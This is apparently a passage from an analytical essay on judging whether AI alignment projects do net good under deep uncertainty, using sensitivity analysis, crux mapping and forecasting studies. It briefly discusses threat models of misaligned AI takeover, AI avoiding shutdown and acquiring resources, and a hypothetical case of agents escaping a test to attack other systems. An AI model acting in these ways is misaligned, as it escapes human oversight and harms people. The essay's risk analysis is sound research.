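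DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, but thinks there is a principled threshold. Two acts are incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Eating a sandwich is far from that threshold. We understand sandwiches and digestion well enough to be almost certain that the sandwich won't kill us, and we would have to invent a hidden mechanism to think otherwise. Even without that understanding, we could rely on the billions of sandwiches people have eaten safely.

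Judgments about the long-run effects of a safety project can't rest on experience of similar cases or on a track record. Nobody has seen a society with AI systems far more capable than people, and the results of attempts to improve the far future can't be observed yet.

Gregory Lewis's forecasting record seems to offer some support, and DiGiovanni gives it a little weight. But our guesses about the long run might follow something other than the truth, such as a bias in which possibilities occur to us, and he sees no clear way to weigh that risk against the record.

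*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries about cluelessness to radical skepticism, the doubt that we know anything about the world outside our minds. If we could believe only what we can prove to a determined skeptic, we would believe almost nothing. The comparison is fair to the extent that DiGiovanni demands a justification for every best guess and finds none of the justifications adequate. But unlike the radical skeptic, he accepts ordinary knowledge about sandwiches and jobs, and he gives specific reasons why it doesn't extend to the far future.

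*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) offers a different account of how a new argument changes someone's mind. Ben West points out that people who learn of such an argument often already had all the relevant facts but had not yet put them together. On this view, an estimate is the current output of a calculation that is still running, and a new argument supplies a step that someone else has worked out. This makes unawareness look more like Lewis's fragile credence. A defender of DiGiovanni's view would ask why we should trust the output of a calculation that has barely started.

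Jim Buhler explored where the threshold lies through a story about a train whose passengers disagree about when to get off. At the first stop, they choose whether to press a button that is guaranteed to make humanity vanish, and hardly anyone who thinks extinction is bad suspends judgment. At the next, they choose whether to stop a hostile superintelligent AI that would probably kill everyone. Later choices include preventing a nuclear strike and trying to persuade a government to take nuclear war more seriously. With each stop, it becomes easier to imagine the act backfiring. For example, if humanity survived an attack, it might be better prepared for the next one.

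The button refutes the most extreme version of DiGiovanni's conclusion, though he never meant to defend that version. He can't appeal to the size of the future alone, because pressing the button would affect the whole future too. He has to argue that all real choices are past the point where judgment fails, and Buhler doubts that anyone can say exactly where that point is. Some choices may still lie past it, but not knowing where it is makes "every pair of acts" a much bolder claim than "many".

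### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to use evidence to do as much good as possible, announced an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique, plus smaller prizes. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, report 76 entries. Elliott Thornley won first place, with Magnus Vinding and an author using the name Impartial Partially sharing second. The judges did not award the large prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

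That is weak evidence for the argument, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself; Jesse Clifton, who has worked on these ideas with him; and Mogensen, who had defended a similar conclusion.

Thornley attacks both the normative premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement is true, so your credences in it run from below 1% to above 99%. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 people if the statement is true, a gamble that saves 100 if it is false, or an option that saves one person for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain rescue under every probability function, so by the normative premise you can't justifiably prefer either gamble to it. Yet the certain rescue isn't the best option under any function, and Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose it.

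Suppose you can flip a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. This saves 50 people in expectation, whatever the chance that the statement is true. The coin flip is therefore better than the certain rescue under every function, and someone who accepts DiGiovanni's standard has to prefer it. Thornley points out that, more generally, if an act isn't best under any function, some random mixture of other acts beats it under all of them, given standard mathematical assumptions.

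The opposite of the invented technique does harm under misaligned takeover and good under a seizure of power. Neither technique is better than doing nothing under every function, but choosing between them by coin flip is worth +1 in expectation under either threat model.

Thornley believes that many real acts are never best. He doubts that any amount of reflection on our present evidence would show that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than giving $4.99 or $5.01. A commenter pointed out a gap in this test, since an amount that isn't better than its neighbours could still tie with them. Thornley recommends choosing an act that is the single best under at least one function, such as the function we would name if forced to give precise numbers. Following this recommendation is almost the same as acting on our best guess.

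Clifton found the argument neat but gave such acts little weight. An act can be best under one function and terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. He was also reluctant to say we must prefer the coin flip when we know that, once the coin has landed, we will no longer prefer the act it selects.

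Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no act is ever preferable to another, if the principles he takes from DiGiovanni are correct. It helps a researcher much less when the only options are to pursue the technique or leave it alone. Each option is best under some functions, so Thornley's rule permits both.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, focuses on maximality, the rule that one act is better than another only if it is better under every probability function we consider. Suppose an act's expected effect ranges, across these functions, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group of people. Even if the extra nanosecond is expected under only one function, the choice between this act and doing nothing is indeterminate. If a tiny piece of evidence then rules out that function, the act suddenly becomes clearly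 better. Vinding thinks our preference should change gradually, and that one act can be better supported than another without being better under every function.

One of his suggestions is to compare two acts by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges of expected values by half the sum of the ranges' widths. With an untrusted share of 20%, the technique's range was −1.0 to +2.6, so it scores about 0.5 against doing nothing. With a share of 50%, it scores 0.2. A score above 1 means that the whole range is positive, as it is for the study of unintended goals at both shares.

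Clifton objected that this measure can rank two acts differently when we add the same background consequences to both, which shouldn't affect which one is better. Vinding accepted this but thought it less of a defect than letting one function block a conclusion that all the others support. DiGiovanni's main objection, in the comments, was that the ends of the ranges are too vague. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of two acts, he sees no reason to think the upper end is further from zero than the lower one. If he is right, the midpoint has no clear sign. Vinding replied that for some strategies the arguments in favor are stronger than those against, and that indeterminacy would be much rarer under a graded rule.

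Vinding's criticism is persuasive when a few implausible functions prevent an otherwise clear verdict. The technique is a harder case, because the argument that it does harm doesn't depend on outliers. People with serious, well-informed views assign high credence to a seizure of power.

The essay by Impartial Partially defends a way of setting some consequences aside. We ask whether an act would be better or worse for each person, ignore the people for whom we can't tell, and decide on the basis of the others. The argument is that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so if one person has a clear complaint against an act and nobody else has a clear complaint either way, it seems wrong to override that person because of a verdict about the total.

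This directly challenges the normative premise, and DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him toward this version of the idea. He still doubted it would guide action, because even a donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Mogensen thought the method might depend on how we decide who counts as the same person in different possible futures.

If the approach works, it helps a bednet donor more than an alignment researcher. The donor can point to children who would otherwise die. The researcher's technique would benefit or harm nearly everyone alive in a catastrophe, depending on the catastrophe, so there may be nobody for whom its effect is clear. DiGiovanni says that people who reject the normative premise in this way should arguably prioritize causes with nearer benefits.

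### If only the coming decades count

Some people do alignment research because they and their children might die in an AI catastrophe, and they give little thought to the next billion years. Most of the argument about misaligned AI and benevolent humans is irrelevant to them, because they don't care which would govern distant galaxies more wisely. If a takeover would kill billions of people alive today, preventing it is good, and the first of DiGiovanni's two ways to fail largely disappears.

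The project still has to make a takeover less likely. DiGiovanni guesses that the safeguards could do anything from lowering the chance of a future under misaligned AI by two percentage points to raising it by one, so the sign would be uncertain even if that chance were all that mattered.

DiGiovanni also thinks a short horizon gives less protection than it seems to, because the number of unfamiliar things that could happen matters more than the number of years. If AI speeds up technological change enough, foreseeing the next decade might be as hard as foreseeing the whole twentieth century was in 1900.

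The comparison is apt, but it also shows the limits of the argument. A person in 1900 could not have predicted nuclear weapons, but could have known that preventing a world war would be good for the people who would otherwise have to fight it. They just had no reliable way to prevent one. A researcher who cares about the coming decades is in a similar position, but can study some of the ways a project could backfire, such as whether companies that adopt new safeguards take more risks elsewhere. Researchers can learn about several of the steps that lead to a project's final effect on the chance of catastrophe, even though they can't observe that effect itself.

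A shorter horizon also limits how bad an unforeseen consequence can be, because the worst that can happen to people in the coming decades is roughly what the known threat models describe. An unforeseen effect could do much more harm than the technique's +10 of good only if it raised the odds of such a catastrophe by much more than the intended effect lowers them. That is possible, but a researcher would usually need a specific reason to expect it.

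The −10 row of the earlier table is then the most relevant. In that row, the study of unintended goals keeps its sign unless unforeseen consequences get more than 28% of all credence, while the technique loses its sign at 7%. A shorter horizon doesn't resolve the technique's original conflict, since people could also use obedient AI to seize power within the next few decades.

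## What sensitivity analysis can show

A researcher who sets unforeseen consequences aside still has to put numbers on the foreseen ones, and could reasonably have picked different numbers. Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a verdict with different inputs to see which changes reverse it. The break-even shift came from one such analysis, which varied the credences and kept the values fixed. We can also vary the values and keep the credences fixed, vary one credence and one value together, or have a computer vary all the inputs at once.

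### Varying one or two inputs

At credences of 45%, 45% and 10%, the technique's expected value falls to zero when the harm it does under a seizure of power rises from 8 to 9.8. The table shows how far each input has to move, with the others fixed, to bring the expected value to zero. The table includes the study of unintended goals, which was worth +10, −1 and −1.

| Input | Technique | Study of unintended goals |
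|---|---|---|
| Benefit under misaligned takeover | from 10 to 8.2 | from 10 to 1.2 |
| Harm under a seizure of power | from 8 to 9.8 | from 1 to 9.8 |
| Harm from earlier deployment | from 1 to 9 | from 1 to 40.5 |
| Weight of harm relative to good | from 1 to 1.2 | from 1 to 8.2 |

The figure for earlier deployment hardly affects the verdict, so a researcher who can't decide between −1 and −3 would do better to work on the other figures. For the verdict on the technique to hold, the estimates of its benefit and of its harm under a seizure of power have to be right to within about a fifth, and nobody can estimate the damage from a future dictatorship that well. The verdict on the study would stay the same even if its estimates were much further off.

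The last row is for people who think doing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025), a guide to deciding whether to implement an intervention, multiplies harms by a factor and recommends checking whether other plausible factors change the decision. Two people who agree on every credence and value could still disagree about the technique because one counts harm 25% more heavily.

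Changing one input at a time can miss a combination of changes that makes the value negative. The technique is still worth +0.44 if 2 points of credence move from misaligned takeover to a seizure of power, and +0.35 if the harm is 9 instead of 8. With both changes, it is worth −0.03.

To see every such combination, we can draw a map with credence in misaligned takeover along the bottom and the harm under a seizure of power up the side. Earlier deployment keeps its 10%, and a seizure of power gets the rest. If *p* is the credence in misaligned takeover and *h* is the harm, the expected value is zero along the line

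*h* = (10*p* − 0.1) / (0.9 − *p*).

| Credence in misaligned takeover | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at which the sign changes | 2.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 34.5 |

The technique is good in expectation below the line and bad above it. The original estimate, 45% and a harm of 8, is just below the line. The map can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter. One person might estimate 60% and a harm of 15, and another 50% and a harm of 5, but both should approve of the technique.

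### Sampling the inputs

A map can show only two inputs. With more, people usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If 30% of the results are negative, an analyst would naturally report a 30% chance that the project is a bad idea.

Suppose we hold the other inputs fixed and draw the credence in misaligned takeover evenly from 20% to 70%, and the harm evenly from 4 to 16, which is half to double the original estimate. About 48% of the draws give a negative expected value. If we keep the same limits but spread the harm evenly by ratio, so that half the draws fall between 4 and 8 and half between 8 and 16, only 41% are negative, although we have learned nothing new about the technique.

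If the researcher actually believes one of these distributions, its percentage is the probability that the correct inputs would give the technique a negative expected value. But the researcher doesn't need that probability to decide, because the average over all the draws is the expected value. That average is −0.1 for the first distribution and +0.5 for the second. Most draws from the first distribution are positive, but the largest harms pull the average below zero.

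If the researcher chose the limits only to see what would happen, the 48% describes the region they chose to explore and is not a probability.

### What an answer would be worth

The value of information is how much the expected value of a decision rises if a question is answered before deciding. Someone who knew which threat model was true would use the technique only if the true model was misaligned takeover. That policy has an expected value of 45% × 10, or 4.5, compared with 0.8 for going ahead without knowing, so the value of information is 3.7. For the study of unintended goals, the expected value would rise from 3.95 to 4.5, a gain of only 0.55.

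No real inquiry would be that conclusive. Suppose a test indicates whether misaligned takeover is the main danger, and is right 80% of the time whichever threat model is true. A researcher who goes ahead with the technique only after a favorable result can expect

0.8 × 4.5 − 0.2 × 3.7 = 2.86,

which is a gain of 2.06. (The 3.7 in this formula is the expected harm from the other two cases.) The same test is worth nothing to someone deciding about the study. Even after an unfavorable result, the study's possible benefit outweighs its possible harm, so the researcher would do it anyway.

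| How often the test is right | Gain for the technique | Gain for the study |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.06 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.88 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 3.70 | 0.55 |

The test must be right more than 55% of the time to help with the technique, and more than 89% of the time to help with the study. Inquiry is most useful for projects whose sign is uncertain, because that is where it is most likely to change what the researcher does.

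The test is also worth more to some people than to others. The colleague who puts the probability of misaligned takeover at 70% would go ahead with the technique whatever the 80% test showed, so the test is worth nothing to them. The colleague who puts it at 20% would reject the technique without the test, and gains 0.46 from having it.

Someone with imprecise credences also has a reason to inquire, because they may be sure that learning the true threat model would be valuable even when they can't say whether the technique is good. When the untrusted share of credence is 20%, for example, the sign of the technique's value is indeterminate, but learning the true threat model is worth between 3.0 and 4.1 under every credence function in the set.

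A test is useful only if its result arrives in time. Suppose again that another group would publish the technique six months later, and that its effects build up evenly until then. Each month of waiting loses a sixth of the project's value, good or bad. The 80% test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 4.3 months, and even a perfect test isn't worth waiting five months for. The researcher could lose less time by developing the technique while waiting for the result, then deciding only whether to publish it. But nobody has a test for which catastrophe is coming, and research on the question might take years.

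### Models in which safety work can backfire

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies how to do the most good, released a cost-effectiveness model in 2023 that compares work on global health, farmed animals and existential risk. Users choose a distribution for each input, and the software draws 150,000 independent samples. In each sample, it also randomly determines whether certain critical events go well.

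In most samples, a project to reduce existential risk achieves nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the project failed to stop one. In some, it saves humanity, which may then survive for thousands of years and spread through the galaxy. In others, it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

The placeholder inputs for a large project on AI misalignment included a 97.3% chance that it would have no effect. If it had an effect, there was a 70% chance that it would lower the risk and a 30% chance that it would raise the risk, by 30% as much as a success would lower it. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected value would be zero if a backfire were 2.3 times as large as a success, instead of 0.3 times.

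Even so, when Rethink Priorities allowed for a very long future, the expected value of such work swung between positive and negative from one run to the next. A few samples with enormous futures account for most of the total, so the sign of a run depends on whether the project happens to save or destroy more of them. The inputs still imply a definite answer, and the results stabilize after billions of samples, so this differs from the sign uncertainty that troubles the researcher with the technique.

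Correlations between inputs are harder to handle because the software draws each input separately. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would colonize space quickly, the value of reducing existential risk might be "massively negative".

Suppose a project has a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, and the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000. If the chance of a backfire doesn't depend on the future's value, the project is worth about +200. Now suppose the project never backfires when the future is worth 1, but has a 60% chance of backfiring when the future is worth 1,000. The overall chance of a backfire is still 30%, but the project is worth about −100.

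Rethink Priorities had no specific reason to expect this correlation, and the opposite one would make the project look better. They thought that without a particular correlation to put in, the model's answer might be the best available. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the answer as secure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists better methods for dependencies and for rare, extreme outcomes among the field's needs. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and Kryś wrote that rigorous quantitative methods for assessing the risks of advanced AI were still absent.

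Rethink Priorities' model also can't capture the technique's main conflict, because its section on existential risk is about preventing extinction. A dictatorship that left nearly everyone alive would not count as extinction.

A much simpler model gives safety measures a negative value. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI developers to a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, a safety measure lowers expected utility if AI systems are bound to fail, if more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and if the measure makes systems more powerful by the time they fail.

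The most questionable assumption is that failure is inevitable, but relaxing it slightly doesn't reverse the conclusion. Suppose a measure makes failure three times as bad but sometimes prevents it altogether. Ignoring any benefits of the AI itself, the measure does good only if it prevents failure more than two-thirds of the time, because the severity of failure matters as much as its probability.

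Most calculations make a fixed assumption about whether the long-run future will be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, varies that assumption. It argues that if we know nothing about whether the future will be good, we should give equal credence to good futures and equally bad ones. The expected value of the long-run future is then zero, so the only value in preventing extinction is saving the people who would die in it. With these equal credences, the preprint finds that reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

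The calculation shows how much of the usual case for preventing extinction depends on optimism about the far future. But the exact zero comes from the principle of indifference, and the reasons for expecting a good future and a bad one aren't symmetrical.

### Searching for the conditions of failure

Robust decision making is a method from RAND, an American research institute, for choosing a plan without first agreeing on probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it when nobody can make a trustworthy best estimate of the future. Analysts simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan, or prepare a response to those conditions, and test it again. The sampling resembles a Monte Carlo simulation, but analysts don't have to believe the distributions,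 because they use the samples to find where the plan fails rather than how often.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* explains the idea with the board game Othello. A player who plans for the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. A better approach is to test a general rule, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, in billions of simulated games. If the rule does badly in the endgame, the player can use it until then and work out a different rule for the endgame. For more complicated plans, analysts use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method to find simple descriptions of the cases in which a plan fails.

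One such description for the technique is "credence in misaligned takeover below 40% and harm above 8". In the first of the two simulations, this region contains about 55% of the negative draws and no positive ones. That adds little to what the map already showed. The search is more useful if it suggests a change to the project. Suppose the researcher gives the technique only to developers who promise to keep it away from users, and this lowers the benefit from 10 to 9 and the harm from 8 to 4. The expected value rises from +0.8 to +2.15, and the break-even shift rises from 4.4 points to about 17. But if the developers are the people most likely to seize power, the restriction may not lower the harm at all.

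There is little sign that anyone has used the full method on AI. The researcher who gave the Othello example knew of nobody doing so in AI governance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that testing across many possible futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI", although planners have used related methods for American defence and Dutch flood protection. It proposes working out which capabilities a government would need in a wide range of AI crises, because this is easier than comparing the risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing for a single estimate.

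A researcher can do a version of this without a computer. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. This is difficult for many proposals, because the writer has to say who does what and why. A researcher assessing the technique should write the harmful scenario with the same care. If the researcher struggles to explain how people seizing power would get the technique, or why they would need it, −8 is probably too pessimistic.

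Robust decision making postpones judgments about probability but still requires them. Almost any plan fails in some of several thousand futures, and someone has to decide which failures are worth guarding against. We already know that the alignment technique fails if people use it to seize power, but deciding whether to accept that risk requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is.

### Whether a model can bound the harm

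St. Jules, who found himself clueless about most AI projects, hoped that building a model and testing its inputs might remove the ambiguity or make it too small to matter, but he wasn't confident that it would. He also thought it inappropriate to rely on a single distribution without trying other reasonable ones, and when he considered those, he still saw ambiguity.

DiGiovanni's calculation with four possible futures is itself a sensitivity analysis. He thinks it shows the problem but does not solve it, because the sign depends on figures that nobody can justify, and further calculation does not justify them.

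St. Jules's hope is realistic for projects like the study of unintended goals. The harm from that study under a seizure of power could be nine times the estimate without changing the verdict, so people can approve of the study without agreeing on the figure. However, this test covers only the harms included in the model. Rethink Priorities similarly warned, about its own work, that leaving out important considerations makes the range of results too narrow.

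Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models. This can help because one author may think of something another has missed, but the models have to be fairly independent. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that if several think tanks adapt the same basic model, their versions may all fail in the same unforeseen way.

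DiGiovanni is right that calculation can't narrow a range. If the harm could be anywhere from 4 to 16, a million draws won't change that. But a sensitivity analysis can show which range is worth narrowing, and narrowing it may be easier than forecasting which catastrophe is coming. Suppose the researcher studied how people would use the technique to seize power and found that the harm could not exceed 6. If the credence in earlier deployment stayed at 10%, anyone with a credence of at least 35% in misaligned takeover could then approve of the technique.

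## What mapping cruxes can show

Sensitivity analysis shows a researcher which figures to work on, but when two people disagree, the figure that matters most to one may not matter to the other. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's verdict on a project. To find cruxes, two people each list the claims their verdict depends on and ask, for each one, whether they would change their mind if it were false. They then look for a question that could change either person's mind, depending on the answer.

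Two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, accept the technique's values of +10, −8 and −1. Ana's credences are 60% in misaligned takeover, 30% in a seizure of power and 10% in earlier deployment, so the technique is worth +3.5 to her. Ben's are 30%, 60% and 10%, so it is worth −1.9 to him.

### Going through the claims

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) gives three reasons safety projects fail: they address the wrong problem, their solution doesn't work, or they carry out a good solution badly. It also warns that a project can have users, citations and funding and still make things worse. Ana and Ben therefore can't judge the technique by waiting to see whether it becomes popular. If every AI company adopts it, its effects will be larger, but they could still be good or bad.

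The table shows what the technique would be worth to each of them if one of the claims behind its values were false.

| If this claim were false | Ana (+3.5) | Ben (−1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| The technique helps prevent misaligned takeover | −2.5 | −4.9 |
| The technique helps people seize power | +5.9 | +2.9 |
| Earlier deployment does harm | +3.6 | −1.8 |

Ana would drop the technique if it didn't help prevent a takeover, perhaps because it fails on systems that hide their goals. Ben would approve of it if people seizing power had no use for it. Neither needs to discuss earlier deployment.

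People naturally argue for the claims that matter most to them, which can waste time. Ana could spend an afternoon proving that the technique helps prevent takeovers, but Ben already believes that and rejects the technique anyway. She would do better to find out whether people could really use it to seize power. If they couldn't, she and Ben would agree, but otherwise the disagreement would remain, because Ana has already taken that risk into account.

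### A question that could change both verdicts

Ana and Ben also disagree about which catastrophe is more likely, and evidence about that could change either verdict. To update on an observation, we multiply the credence in each threat model by the probability of the observation under that model, then scale the results to add up to 100%. Because of the scaling, only the ratios between the observation's probabilities under the different models matter.

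Ben breaks even after an observation that is 1.63 times as likely if misaligned takeover is the main danger as if it isn't. His credences are then about 41%, 50% and 8%. Ana starts further from zero, so she needs stronger evidence to break even. Her observation must be 2.4 times as likely if the main danger is something else as if it is misaligned takeover.

Suppose Ana and Ben could use the imaginary test for whether misaligned takeover is the main danger. The table shows what the technique would be worth after each result.

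| How often the test is right | Result points to takeover | Result points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ana +5.0, Ben −0.3 | Ana +1.9, Ben −3.2 |
| 65% | Ana +5.7, Ben +0.5 | Ana +1.0, Ben −3.8 |
| 80% | Ana +7.7, Ben +3.7 | Ana −1.8, Ben −5.4 |

The 60% test changes neither verdict, and the 65% test can change only Ben's. The 80% test is a crux for both of them, because they would agree on what to do after either result. They also have a reason to agree to this test in advance, since each expects the result to support their own view. Ana thinks there is a 56% chance that the result will point to takeover, and Ben thinks there is a 62% chance that it won't.

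The evidence has to distinguish misaligned takeover from a seizure of power. If Ana and Ben learned only that earlier deployment posed no danger, Ana would value the technique at +4.0 and Ben at −2.0, a wider gap than before.

### Disagreements about how bad each outcome is

Now suppose two people have the same credences of 45%, 45% and 10%, but one puts the technique's harm under a seizure of power at 8 and the other at 16. Their expected values are then +0.8 and −2.8. Evidence about which catastrophe is coming cannot show who is right about the harm.

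Such evidence could still make their disagreement irrelevant. If the figure for earlier deployment stays at 10%, the person who says 8 approves of the technique when their credence in misaligned takeover is above about 41%, and the person who says 16 approves when theirs is above about 56%. They give opposite verdicts only when their credence is between those two figures, and strong enough evidence could move them both out of that range.

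Such evidence can't change the verdict of someone who thinks the technique does harm under every threat model. A person who accepts DiGiovanni's second estimate, in which benevolent humans do worse than misaligned AI, might value the technique at −2, −8 and −1. The person who says 8 would agree with that person only if evidence lowered the credence in misaligned takeover below about 41%.

These people need to discuss other questions. Some are partly factual, such as whether a dictatorship that relied on obedient AI would ever end. Others are moral, such as whether a long dictatorship is worse than extinction. If they learn early that these are the questions to discuss, they could avoid a year of arguing about warning signs.

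### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for cruxes between people who disagree about AI. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists well informed about the subject.

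The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median initial forecast was 0.10% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. On the calls, they had to summarize each other's views and then propose cruxes. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four, some of them repeats. Nearly all the questions were about events by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

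Their views hardly converged. The median skeptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the political response to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4, rather than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

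The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. The skeptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%.

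| METR's conclusion | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No such conclusion by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR did *not* find the abilities, the concerned participant would become less worried and the two would move closer together. If it did find them, the gap would grow. Other skeptics would react much more strongly to such a finding. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of it happening.

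The 5% figure is less disappointing than it looks. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect to change their mind much. For example, they can't think they are more than 10% likely to later put it at 1% or higher, because that alone would make their present estimate more than 0.1%. Events before 2030 may also be weak evidence about the rest of the century. And since participants considered each question separately, the study can't show how much of the gap several answers together would close.

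The exercise was more successful at locating the disagreement, much of which was about timing. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450.

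The skeptics also placed less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and more in the observation that the world usually changes slowly. For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people who reasoned like them would change their minds. The median skeptic would not have changed their view at all if prominent alignment researchers had become much less worried.

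### When the same event points both ways

The question most likely to widen the groups' disagreement was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential risk by 2030. One concerned participant, who started at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The skeptic paired with this participant started near zero and would stay there either way.

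By the concerned participant's own figures, these two answers average out at 30%, because people with consistent credences can't expect to become more worried on average. The concerned participant put the chance that the researchers would change their minds at 20%, while the skeptic put it at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two figures, which made the more worrying answer likelier than the concerned participant believed, so the gap was expected to grow by about 10%. Whether we expect a crux to bring people together can depend on whose forecast of the answer we use.

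Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten said they would be more worried about existential catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI with such large effects would be dangerous.

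Even the same person may interpret an event differently after more thought. Participants considered two disasters caused by AI within three years of each other, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion in damage, and the second ten times as bad. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their initial estimate. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting, but we can't tell that from the medians.

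These forecasts don't show whether participants thought the events themselves would do good or harm. Someone might be more worried after the United States passed strict AI laws, taking them as a sign that something alarming had happened, and still think the laws reduced the danger. Most participants seem to have answered this way, including everything they would infer from the event. That is the right way to update a credence, but a researcher choosing a project needs to know what the project itself would cause.

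### Total risk and the balance between risks

A dictatorship that left most people alive would not count as an existential catastrophe in this study unless the economy also collapsed for a million years. The main question is therefore of little use for judging the technique, whose value depends on how the risk of misaligned takeover compares with the risk of a seizure of power.

If half of all credence goes to worlds in which nothing goes badly wrong, an observation twice as likely under each of the three threat models as in those safe worlds would raise the technique's value only from +0.4 to about +0.5. Such an observation could never make the technique harmful, however informative it was about total risk.

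The main question in *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), has the same difficulty. The study asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions, which show how the answer to one question should change the probability of another. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website, it involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The main question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Many seizures of power would leave far more people alive than that, so a good indicator for this question could be a poor one for the technique.

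The "Roots of Disagreement" study came closer to the balance in a separate survey of long-term outcomes. These are some of the median probabilities participants gave for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
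| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The groups differ about the balance between the risks as well as the total. If the top row (12% and 0.02%) stands for misaligned takeover and the bottom row (2% and 4%) for a seizure of power, the technique is worth about +1.0 to the concerned group and −0.3 to the skeptics. The two groups would then disagree about it much as Ana and Ben do.

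The match is rough because misuse can make people miserable without anyone seizing power. The comparison also leaves out cases in which AI itself makes people's lives much worse. If skeptics count those cases as misaligned takeovers and think they are likely enough, the technique could be good by their figures too.

### Reading an incident

People rarely agree in advance on how to interpret real events. Suppose a company's AI agents break out of a test and attack another company's computers. People who fear misaligned takeover will notice that nobody told the agents to do this. People who fear a seizure of power may focus more on what the agents could do for someone who controlled them, and people worried about a race may blame the company for testing them carelessly. Each group can honestly say that the incident fits its view.

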